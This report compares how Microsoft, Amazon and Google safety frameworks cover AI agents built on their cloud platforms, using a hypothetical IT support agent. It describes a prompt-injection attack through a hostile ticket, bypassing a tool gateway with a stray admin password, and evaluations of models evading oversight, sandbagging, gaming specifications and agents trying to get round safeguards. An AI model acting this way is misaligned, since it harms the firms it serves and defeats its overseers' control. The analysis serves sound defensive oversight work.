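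Microsoft keeps some duties that no customer could take over. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Outside researchers also found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log, so the customer's own records would have been incomplete. Microsoft had recorded the activity in a separate system. It analysed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

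### Identity and runtime controls

Microsoft also sells or gives away tools that help customers meet their responsibilities. Entra Agent ID, generally available since April 2026, gives each agent its own identity. A customer can use it to limit a support agent to the permissions it needs, log what the agent signs in to, and find agents that no longer have an owner. A "blueprint" applies the same security settings to a group of similar agents.

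The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, is an open format for rules about what an agent may do. Software enforces the rules at fixed points, such as before the agent calls a model, runs a tool or returns an answer. A firm using the format could require human approval before its agent runs any script on more than one laptop. A malicious support ticket might cause the model to request the script on every laptop, but ordinary code would still block the request. The rule would not stop the agent from running a harmful script on a single laptop, so its value depends on how well the firm has anticipated the attack.

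Other controls depend on a model or classifier, so they can miss things. Prompt Shields scans for hostile instructions. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from genuine instructions. Task Adherence compares an agent's planned action with the user's request and the developer's design before the agent acts. Foundry's guided set-up recommends controls based on the agent's audience, data and purpose.

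Customers can also test the agents they build. ASSERT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, turns written rules into test cases and can keep running them after launch. Microsoft (2025) has also previewed an AI Red Teaming Agent that automates attacks on models and complete agents. With these tools, a firm with few security specialists can realistically do some testing of its agents, although someone still has to decide what an agent should never do.

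Such protection can be optional, as the memory feature shows. In its guidance on memory safety, Microsoft describes logging memory operations in its own copilots, checking stored memories for hostile instructions before an agent uses them, and sending the records to its security monitoring system. It suggests that other organisations "adopt similar practices". A customer building an agent to attack other people's systems would have no reason to do so, and rules that customers write themselves do little to prevent their own misuse.

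### Microsoft's own agent on Copilot Studio

Microsoft used Copilot Studio to build Ask Microsoft, an agent on its websites that answers questions about product support, selection, pricing and licensing. Several specialised agents behind it cover products such as Azure and Microsoft 365. Microsoft introduced it in stages, compared versions on live traffic and could pause or reverse a change. The agent links to its sources and can hand a customer over to a person.

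The team also runs automated evaluations of the agent's safety and groundedness (whether the source material supports its answers) and halts deployment if the agent falls short of the required quality. The Developer Chapter applies because Microsoft built the agent itself, even though the company presents the case as an example of responsible deployment.

Another organisation building a question-answering agent could sensibly copy this approach, but it is less useful for an agent that takes actions. A wrong answer from Ask Microsoft may lead a buyer to choose the wrong licence, whereas the IT support agent could disable a laptop. Microsoft reports faster responses, fewer chats that need human support and more product sign-ups, but no scores from the safety evaluations. The case covers one agent with a known purpose, so it doesn't show how Microsoft tested Copilot Studio for the other agents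 people might build there.

### Frontier models from other developers

The Standard is least clear when another company's frontier model runs on Microsoft's platform. As Microsoft describes them, the Developer Chapter applies to Microsoft's own AI technologies and the Deployer Chapter applies to other companies' applications. An outside model in Foundry's catalogue, such as Anthropic's Claude, is neither, so neither chapter plainly governs the decision to offer it.

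As a result, the Deployer Chapter would apply if Microsoft gave its employees a customer-service application that another firm had built on Claude, but, oddly, it doesn't apply if Microsoft offers Claude itself to every eligible Foundry customer. For the employee application, staff would have to check whether the use was sensitive or prohibited, study the developer's documentation, assess foreseeable misuse and record the remaining risk. They would also need an incident plan and a way to halt the system.

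There is a case for dividing responsibility this way. A deployer can assess an application because it has a particular use, but a model in a catalogue has no particular use until a customer chooses one. It therefore makes sense to wait for the customer's plans before assessing risks such as unfair hiring decisions. But a company can test for severe risks before any customer has a plan, because whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid depends mainly on its abilities and tools.

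The requirements for platform services might fill the gap. Foundry Agent Service is Microsoft's own technology, and the team behind it must "know" which capabilities it integrates. Adding a frontier model could count as a change that triggers the scenario requirements for frontier models. Microsoft also expects the new structure to make components easier to review across the layers. On this reading, the Foundry team would have to consider the outside model and the harness together, as platform coverage requires.

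Microsoft's wording suggests a narrower reading, because it refers to "core and scenario model requirements" that hold teams to the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework. If those requirements apply only to the model layer, they bind teams that develop or substantially retrain models, and a platform team that just connects a model would have no frontier duties. Like the framework, they would also not cover hosted models that Microsoft has not changed.

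Microsoft's past practice suggests that it reviews some outside models. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists "every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service" among the releases Microsoft reviewed before deployment, and OpenAI developed those models. But the statement covers only one developer and doesn't specify whether the reviewers tested for severe risks. Microsoft gives no similar assurance in its 2026 report, although Copilot Studio customers can now also choose models from Anthropic and xAI. If the firm moves its IT support agent to Claude, it can reasonably expect Microsoft to have assessed the harness, but Microsoft has published no commitment to test the harness with Claude for severe risks.

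## What covers agents built on Amazon Bedrock?

Amazon's frontier framework covers the model behind a Bedrock agent only if Amazon developed that model, and it doesn't cover the agent itself. Amazon has published detailed test results for two of its Nova models, and some of those tests used the model to run an agent. For everything else on Bedrock and AgentCore, Amazon relies on its internal responsible-AI programme, contract terms that bind customers, and security controls that customers can choose to use.

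### Models "developed by Amazon"

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 to meet its Seoul pledge. The opening paragraph promises that "frontier models developed by Amazon" will not expose capabilities that could create severe risks. Amazon uses that phrase, or "Amazon frontier model", throughout the rules on evaluations and safeguards. Microsoft's framework covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it heavily, but Amazon's has no such rule. The rules don't mention Bedrock, agents or hosted models.

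Amazon decides for itself which of its models count as "frontier models", because it doesn't tie the term to an amount of computation, a benchmark score or a law. So far it has interpreted the term fairly broadly. It put Nova 2.0 Lite through the framework's tests, even though it sells that model for everyday reasoning at low cost.

Where Microsoft rates each risk on four levels, Amazon sets a single threshold for each of three risks:

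- **Weapons:** the model can guide a non-expert, beyond what public research and existing tools allow, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

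These thresholds are so high that a model that did nine-tenths of the work of AI research would still fall below the third. Like Microsoft's ratings, the thresholds don't depend on what access an agent's owner has given it.

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. California's frontier AI act took effect on 1 January 2026. Later that month, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2025 text. Both published Nova evaluations therefore follow the original three thresholds, which leave out loss of control, a risk Microsoft has tracked since it revised its own framework.

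### How Amazon decides whether to release a model

Amazon starts with a maximal capability evaluation to find the limits of what a model can do. Staff use automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing resources. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards before deploying it. These can include filtering prompts and outputs, training the model to refuse, and making it resistant to malicious fine-tuning. A safeguards evaluation then tests whether attackers can still reliably get the model to use the dangerous capability. If they can, Amazon must delay deployment until the safeguards improve.

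The evaluation team reports any model that exceeds a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision on release. Amazon brings in outside assessors for some tests, but no outsider has to approve the launch.

Amazon also promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". A new tool in AgentCore doesn't change the underlying model, so it probably doesn't count as such an update, even if it makes agents that use the model more dangerous. Amazon also sets no fixed interval for retesting deployed models, whereas Microsoft sets one of six months for its screening.

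### Nova Premier

The first published evaluation covered Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes benchmarks for each risk, followed by work with human experts. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, assessed the weapons risk. METR, which had also given Amazon feedback on the framework, assessed the AI research risk, and Amazon's security staff assessed the cyberattack risk.

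Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three specialists blind-scored each answer. The model refused 20 prompts, partly deflected 22, and answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the weapons threshold for biology.

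Krishna and colleagues describe this study as exploratory and limited. The threshold depends on whether a novice with the model would get further than one without it. The study didn't measure this, because the specialists graded written answers.

Amazon tested Nova Premier's cyberattack skills with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. The model showed more knowledge of security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but solved no more of the puzzles. Amazon's staff then tried to get it to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in old versions of open-source software. When they moved on to advanced evasion techniques, the model declined or Amazon's content filters intervened.

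The filters make these results harder to interpret. In one puzzle, a filter stopped the model before it could write the final exploit. This shows that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have finished, which a test of maximum ability should measure. METR noted that filters were also active in some of the AI research trials and recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards disabled.

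Nova Premier ran with agent scaffolding in the AI research tests. In RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, the model edited code, ran it in a sandbox and used the results to try again. METR examined transcripts of six tasks and found that every solution either failed or performed much worse than the reference answer.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model, each with its own role and realistic tools, worked together or competed on a research goal. Other AI models checked the agents for unsafe tool use or attempts to get round safeguards, and flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold.

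That decision is consistent with a framework whose thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and fully automated research. But the simulation may be the report's most useful result for a customer building an agent. The judges flagged the more capable model's agents nearly twice as often, and the framework's thresholds did not require Amazon to act on that result.

### Nova 2.0 Lite

Nemesys ran a much larger study for Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the weapons threshold overall but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics, although the framework didn't require this below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues don't report the size of the improvement, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the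 threshold.

The cyber evaluation began with the same kind of puzzles. The new model solved 10% of them alone and 15% with guidance, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for both earlier models. Amazon calls this a 7.5% uplift, which is correct in percentage points, but the unaided score quadrupled. With only 40 puzzles in the set, that meant solving four instead of one. The gains came mostly on easy puzzles.

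Amazon then built an agent around the model and gave it a Linux machine equipped for security testing. The agent attacked practice networks on Hack The Box, a security training platform, and a second agent tried to develop malware. Testers first let the agent work alone, then supplied extra context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. They found that it marginally improved cloud security testing but didn't help a moderately skilled attacker enough to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

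METR reviewed Amazon's scores and RE-Bench transcripts and agreed that the model was below the AI research threshold. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out the possibility that the tests had badly understated the model's ability.

| Risk | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Outside assessor | Use of agent scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Accurate answers to many forbidden biology questions | Meaningful help with planning a radiological attack | Nemesys | None described |
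| Cyberattacks | No better than Nova Pro at security puzzles | Better at easy puzzles; marginal help in realistic tests | None named | Custom agents attacked practice networks and developed malware with Nova 2.0 Lite |
| AI research | Solutions failed or fell well short | Sound coding skills, but no autonomous research | METR | Both models worked as agents on RE-Bench; Nova Premier also took part in simulations |

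Amazon placed both models below all three thresholds. It has published more about how its models behave as agents than Microsoft has for MAI-Thinking-1. But Amazon tested them with custom agents and research benchmarks, and neither report mentions Bedrock Agents or AgentCore. The tests therefore cover the models with tools attached, but don't show how much AgentCore's memory, browser or command line adds to their abilities. The lack of a named outside assessor for cyberattacks also matters, because tools and access can make a large difference to an attacker.

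### Nova Act and Nova Forge

Nova Act is Amazon's service for building agents that operate websites through a browser, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms. It runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues call their results "indicative" of that version's risks. They also write in the same report that the framework requires a risk assessment for "every release" before deployment. On that reading, the custom version should have its own assessment.

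Amazon could reasonably argue that training a model to use websites adds nothing to its knowledge of weapons, but this argument is weaker for cyberattacks. An agent that can operate a website can also operate the web page an administrator uses to control a company's network, and the report describes no tests of that skill. Amazon's evaluation therefore gives some evidence about Nova Act's model, but very little about the service around it or the jobs customers give it.

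Nova Forge, which Amazon introduced in December 2025, raises a different problem because the customer produces the final version of the model. Amazon provides checkpoints, which are copies of a Nova model saved at different stages of training. Customers can continue the training with their own data and run the resulting variant on Bedrock. Amazon has done most of the work on the variant, but the words "developed by Amazon" fit the checkpoint better.

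Amazon says in its framework that it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning that would undo their safety training. But a customer who starts from an early checkpoint gets the model before Amazon has finished that safety training, so the model may have little resistance. METR thought "modest fine-tuning" was unlikely to change its conclusion about Nova Premier, but that judgement concerned only AI research, and Forge allows much heavier training.

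On a responsible reading of the framework, Amazon should test what a determined customer could make from each checkpoint before offering it. The text doesn't clearly require this test or any check of the finished variant.

### From Nova to Ergo

In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of the Nova line, including Premier, the image and video generators, and the multimodal model Omni. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that existing customers keep their support while Amazon focuses on a single new frontier model. Amazon is keeping Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Forge and Nova Act.

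One of the two models with a published evaluation is therefore being phased out. The other model's evaluation now has to serve as evidence for Nova Act too. Outsiders can't calculate the share of Bedrock agents the framework covers without knowing how many agents use each model. But with fewer Amazon models available, customers were more likely to build their agents on another developer's model, which put those agents outside the framework.

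The new model may reverse that trend. On 1 December, Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and agents (*Introducing Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, it scored 21.3%, against Astra's 67.9%. Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, so the framework applies.

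*刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) reports that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At that price, many Bedrock customers could choose it for their agents. They would need to build those agents on AgentCore, because AWS stopped adding models to Bedrock Agents Classic in July.

Amazon's safeguards can do less for Ergo because the company posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under its own licence. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, encouraging people to fine-tune and modify the model. When testers found that Nova 2.0 Lite could help with a radiological attack, Amazon strengthened the filters and monitoring around it. It could do the same for Ergo on Bedrock, but not for copies running on other people's machines. The framework's measures against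 theft of weights also serve no purpose for Ergo, since anyone can download them.

A safe open-weight release therefore depends heavily on the maximal capability evaluation. Testers need to turn the filters off and account for capabilities that fine-tuning could bring out, and it isn't clear that Amazon did either for Nova Premier. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson said in September that companies should release models when they are ready and safe. The framework requires Amazon to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation in connection with its launch. For Ergo, the important details are whether the testers disabled the filters and tried fine-tuning.

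The framework doesn't apply to other developers' models on Bedrock, however capable they are. For example, AWS announced at its re:Invent conference that it will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber there (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026), but the framework doesn't require Amazon to test that model against its threshold for cyberattacks. AWS has red-teamed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the framework didn't require it to.

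### Rules for Amazon, rules for customers and optional tools

Amazon describes the frontier framework as a complement to its broader approach to responsible AI, which has eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. That broader approach is Amazon's nearest equivalent to Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* explains how researchers trained the Nova models to align with several of the dimensions. That account predates AgentCore, and a platform team can't learn from a model's training methods what evidence it needs before releasing a new agent tool.

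The other rules and controls have different legal force, and most of them place the work on the customer.

| Policy or tool | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight responsible-AI dimensions | Set goals for Amazon's own AI | Amazon, through internal governance |
| AI Service Cards | Explain an AI service's intended uses, limits and performance | Amazon has promised to publish frontier evaluation information in model documentation such as these cards |
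| AWS Responsible AI Policy | Bans certain uses of AI and requires safeguards for important decisions | Customer |
| AWS Acceptable Use Policy | Bans illegal activity and attacks on computer systems | Customer |
| AWS Service Terms | Set the legal conditions for each service | Both |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Filters what goes into and comes out of a model | Nobody; optional tool |
| Policy in AgentCore | Blocks tool calls that break the customer's rules | Nobody; optional tool |
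| AWS AI Security Framework | Advises on securing AI systems | Nobody; optional guidance |

The Responsible AI Policy applies to third-party models as well as Amazon's own, so it still binds a customer who switches from Nova to Claude. It bans, among other things, deliberate disinformation and attempts to bypass safety filters. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring someone or diagnosing an illness, must evaluate the risks and arrange suitable testing and human oversight. AWS can ask customers how they intend to use its AI services, but the policy doesn't commit AWS to inspecting their agents.

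The extra duties depend on what an agent decides, so they can fail to cover an agent that is dangerous because of its access. The IT support agent has administrator rights on two thousand laptops, but it probably wouldn't trigger the duties, because resetting someone's network settings isn't normally a consequential decision. A simple agent that ranks job applicants would trigger them.

The Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers from breaking into other people's systems, and AWS can suspend those who do. AWS can therefore stop a customer who builds an agent for cyberattacks, if it notices. The policy gives the firm with the IT support agent much less protection, because someone who sends it a hostile ticket may have no agreement with AWS and would probably ignore one if they did.

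The Service Terms divide responsibility differently depending on the model. A customer who chooses a third-party model on Bedrock must also accept the model developer's terms. Amazon promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over the output of its own Nova models, but that promise doesn't address severe risks.

### The IT support agent on AgentCore

Suppose the firm builds its agent on AgentCore with Nova 2 Lite, and an attacker submits a ticket instructing the agent to run a script on every laptop. If the firm has set up Guardrails, Bedrock can check the ticket for signs of an attack before the model reads it. The firm can also use Guardrails to block certain topics or hide personal information. Guardrails also works with other developers' models, including those outside Bedrock. But it relies partly on AI classifiers, which may miss an attack in a carefully worded ticket.

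If the ticket gets through and the model requests the script, AgentCore's policy service can check the request before the tool runs. The firm writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, or describes them in ordinary English for the service to convert. Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides one that permits it. The firm could permit approved scripts only on the laptop of the person who filed the ticket. Ordinary code would then block the request to change every laptop, as with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification.

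This is a strong control, but the firm has to use it properly. The policy service has a mode for testing rules that records violations without blocking them. The service also checks only the tool calls that pass through AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools. If the firm leaves an administrator's password on the agent's virtual machine, the agent may be able to reach the laptops from its command line, bypassing the gateway. The firm therefore has to restrict the agent's passwords and network access too.

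When the firm switches to Claude, it can keep the same guardrail and Cedar rules, but Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite no longer apply to the model it uses. AWS could find out what AgentCore adds to Claude's abilities by repeating the Hack The Box exercise with Claude running in AWS's own harness. Amazon's framework doesn't require this.

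## What covers agents built on Google's Vertex AI?

Google tests its leading Gemini models for severe risks and tries to test them as parts of the systems people will probably build with them. But its frontier framework doesn't name Vertex AI or any of its agent tools, and it doesn't require an assessment of the platform, a customer's finished agent or another developer's model. Google governs the platform through broad principles, a security programme, contract terms and controls that customers set up themselves.

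### Whose models the framework means

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. This is the newest version listed on its *Frontier Safety* page. The twenty-page document doesn't mention Vertex AI, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Vertex AI's new name), Agent Runtime, the Agent Development Kit or Model Garden. Its scope section limits the framework to severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" and leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices.

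That section doesn't specify whose frontier models it means, but the glossary indicates that they are almost certainly Google's. It defines a frontier model as one whose "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities near or exceed those of other Google models", and the word "other" makes sense only if the frontier model is itself Google's. The rest of the text fits this reading, since Google writes about identifying risks from "our models" and applying safeguards throughout "the lifecycle of our models".

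The definition also compares Google's models with one another, so a small model, or an old Gemini that newer ones have overtaken, can fall outside it. Google says it "may" check whether such a model needs a full assessment, but doesn't promise to. A customer who builds an agent on one of Google's cheaper models therefore can't assume that Google assessed that model for severe risks.

Google uses broader language for its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as the points at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An agent service running Gemini is a system in the ordinary sense, and the Seoul pledge uses nearly the same phrase. However, the glossary defines "model" but not "system", and every step of the procedure starts with a model. Including "systems" implies that a model can become more dangerous as part of a larger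 system, but no clause requires Google to assess the larger system separately.

The framework does allow Google to compare its models with those of other companies. When a Gemini model reaches a misuse threshold, Google may consider whether a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google can conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. The framework does not exclude rival models that Google itself hosts, so in principle a poorly protected open-weight model in Model Garden could help justify the release of a Gemini model. The framework does not require Google to assess the hosted model or reconsider offering it.

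### The thresholds and the April revision

Version 3.1 has two tiers of threshold. The Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and below some of them Google has added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated in April, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the new tier should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

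| Risk | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe results | None |
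| AI research | First level: has substantially accelerated AI progress. Second level: can replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | None |
| Stealth and situational awareness | None | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |

For the misuse risks, Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, points out that Google compares the help a model gives with what would be available in a world without generative AI. This baseline is strict because Google can't place a model below the threshold just because competing chatbots are equally helpful. Google compares the model with competitors only when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

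The last row of the table matters most for agents. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described this risk as "general-purpose AI agents" becoming difficult to control, but treated its thresholds as illustrations and set no rules for accepting the risk. Google has since strengthened this part, and a model that reaches the tracked level now gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk. But Google also dropped both the phrase about agents and a second, higher level for models that could undermine control even while someone monitored their output.

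Google also changed which internal uses need review. In version 3.0, it singled out large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. In version 3.1, it singles out high-risk deployments, such as employees using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. Google therefore considers the model's task when its own staff use it, but the framework has no matching category for customers. If a bank uses a Gemini agent to build security infrastructure, that use doesn't trigger extra review under the framework.

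Google's framework has a similar gap on AI research. Google expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore concludes that stolen weights would be less valuable to a thief, and that the most expensive security isn't justified at the first AI research level. The same reasoning would support testing the workflows, but Google doesn't ask for this in the framework.

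### What happens when Google releases a new Gemini

Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first releasing it to anyone outside the company, which includes offering a new Gemini model on the agent platform. The assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which test the model on specific threats and show how close it is to a critical level. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold could reach the critical level before the next assessment.

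Google may skip the assessment for small private releases, such as to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026) reported that Google classed some restricted releases as low-risk in this way. An early preview for selected cloud customers might also qualify. The framework sets no maximum number of customers and doesn't require Google to consider what access their agents would have.

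Google fully assesses a later version of a model only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the framework required only the first condition. The narrower rule lets Google avoid repeating weapons tests when a model has only become better at translation, but it depends more on Google's judgement. The rule also applies to versions of a model, which Google typically checks for changes after a round of post-training, so if Google gives its managed agent service a better command-line tool without changing Gemini, there is no new version to check.

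The scaffolding clause partly makes up for this. In its evaluations, Google tries to add scaffolding, extra computation and other aids so it can also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Google sells a platform for producing such systems, so it knows unusually well what they will look like. A thorough tester would give Gemini the memory, browser and code execution that Google's customers get. However, Google promises only to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding". Version 3.1 ties the choice of scaffolding to the threat scenarios for each threshold, so testers are more likely to build a hacking agent than an IT support agent.

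After release, Google relies on post-market monitoring, which means learning from incidents and other evidence of how people use the model. Google can then update its safeguards and its assessment of the remaining risk. Monitoring is the only mechanism in the framework that could respond to a particular customer's agent. But Google says only that it will "strive to learn" from monitoring, and the relevant incidents are those in the framework's risk areas.

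Take the IT support agent, first on Gemini and then after the firm's switch to Claude.

| Google's mechanism | Agent on Gemini | Agent on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before first release | Shows whether the model could greatly help with a severe attack; doesn't examine the firm's scripts or permissions | Not required |
| Reassessment | May follow a major Gemini update; doesn't follow a new tool or wider permissions | Not required |
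| Tests with scaffolding | May reveal what Gemini can do with similar tools; unlikely to include a hostile ticket | Not required |
| Post-market monitoring | Could pick up a large cyberattack through the agent; a few disabled laptops would probably fall below its concern | No duty under the framework |

Google defines misuse as threat actors using a model's "critical capabilities" to cause harm, and a hijacked support agent does not fit that definition well. An attacker who gets the agent to run an existing script on two thousand laptops needs no such capability. Almost any competent model could make the request, and the damage would come from the firm's administrator rights.

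The order of the steps makes this worse, because Google weighs the scale of a deployment only once a model has reached a critical level. It treats a model below every critical level as an acceptable risk for deployment. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, told Axios in July that no Gemini model had yet reached one. Until then, Google had no reason under its critical levels to ask whether Gemini was more dangerous as an agent with administrator rights than as a chatbot.

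### How Google assessed Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) recommends the model for "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes" and lists the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform among the places to get it. But Google based most of its conclusion about severe risks on tests of a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google was confident that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level. It reasoned that Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model, had not reached one, and that Flash "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks.

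Cyberattacks were the exception. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and that both models had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google therefore ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that it also stayed below the critical level.

This was a sensible way to divide the work, because if a stronger general model can't guide a novice to a biological weapon, a smaller related model probably can't either. That inference is weaker for hacking, which depends heavily on skill with tools and code, and Google tested that risk again. But the same skills matter for automating AI research and evading oversight, and the Flash card gives no separate results for either.

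The card also gives no scores for the extra cyber tests and doesn't describe the tools Google gave the model. Its safety figures concern chat behaviour, such as the tone of the model's refusals, which scored 8.9% better than Gemini 3 Flash's. Someone choosing a model for an agent can learn from the card that Google looked at cyberattacks again and was satisfied, but not how wide the margin was.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the Pro card to 19 February and the Flash card to 19 May. Google introduced the tracked levels between the two, on 17 April. The Flash card links to the new framework but mentions only critical levels, so readers can't tell whether Google had checked the model against the new tier, including the threshold for stealth. Google later assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash under the April framework, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card cited that assessment in September.

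Google publishes much more about its flagship models. In a separate assessment, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind modelled cyber risk as if Gemini 3 Pro were part of a larger AI system. That is the right starting point for assessing an agent, but the threat model uses a generic system rather than Google's commercial agent service.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes attempts to elicit the model's full ability and outside testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks. Google also examined whether Argon noticed that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed, and assessed it for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", in which a model exploits loopholes in a task or exceeds its instructions. An agent with broad permissions could do real damage in any of these ways, even without an attacker.

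Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated while people remained involved. These findings are useful evidence of how Argon behaves as an agent, and a firm that builds on Argon has better evidence than one that builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, Google organises the results by risk, so the firm would still have to work out how they apply to its own tools and permissions.

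### Who makes the decision

If a model reaches a threshold, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before external deployment. For a critical level, the reviewers also need a safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google doesn't identify the governance function, whereas Microsoft and Amazon at least identify the kinds of executives who receive the results. The governance section added in version 3.1 is three sentences long and refers to clearly allocated responsibilities, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and escalation procedures. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the revision overall but calls this section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

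Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported in August that Google would move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from Google DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models, or bring them closer to colleagues who defend the company's interests in public. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed who approves a release, because the framework doesn't specify who does.

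None of this gives the platform its own approval step. The reviewers decide whether Google may deploy a model, and the framework doesn't require them to approve a new version of Agent Runtime or a new connection between an agent and outside software.

### Rules for the agent tools

Google's AI Principles are its broadest commitment. In the version it adopted in February 2025, Google promises human oversight, rigorous testing and monitoring as it develops and deploys AI. The principles apply to AI products as well as models, so they extend to the agent tools. A critic could cite them to argue that Google should have tested a dangerous tool. But Google imposes the principles on itself, and they don't specify a test that a new agent tool must pass or a result that would stop its release.

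The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is more practical. Google describes it as a way to build security into every layer of its AI systems, from data and infrastructure to models and applications. Its six elements include "harmonized platform-level controls", the closest the Frontier Safety Framework comes to mentioning a platform. Google cites SAIF in that framework as a way to stop people stealing or altering model weights. This protects Gemini from intruders but doesn't limit what an agent can do with permissions its owner has granted.

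Google also publishes SAIF as advice for other organisations. In October 2025 it added guidance on agents, recommending that they have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The firm with the IT support agent would do well to follow all three recommendations, but following SAIF is not a condition of using the platform.

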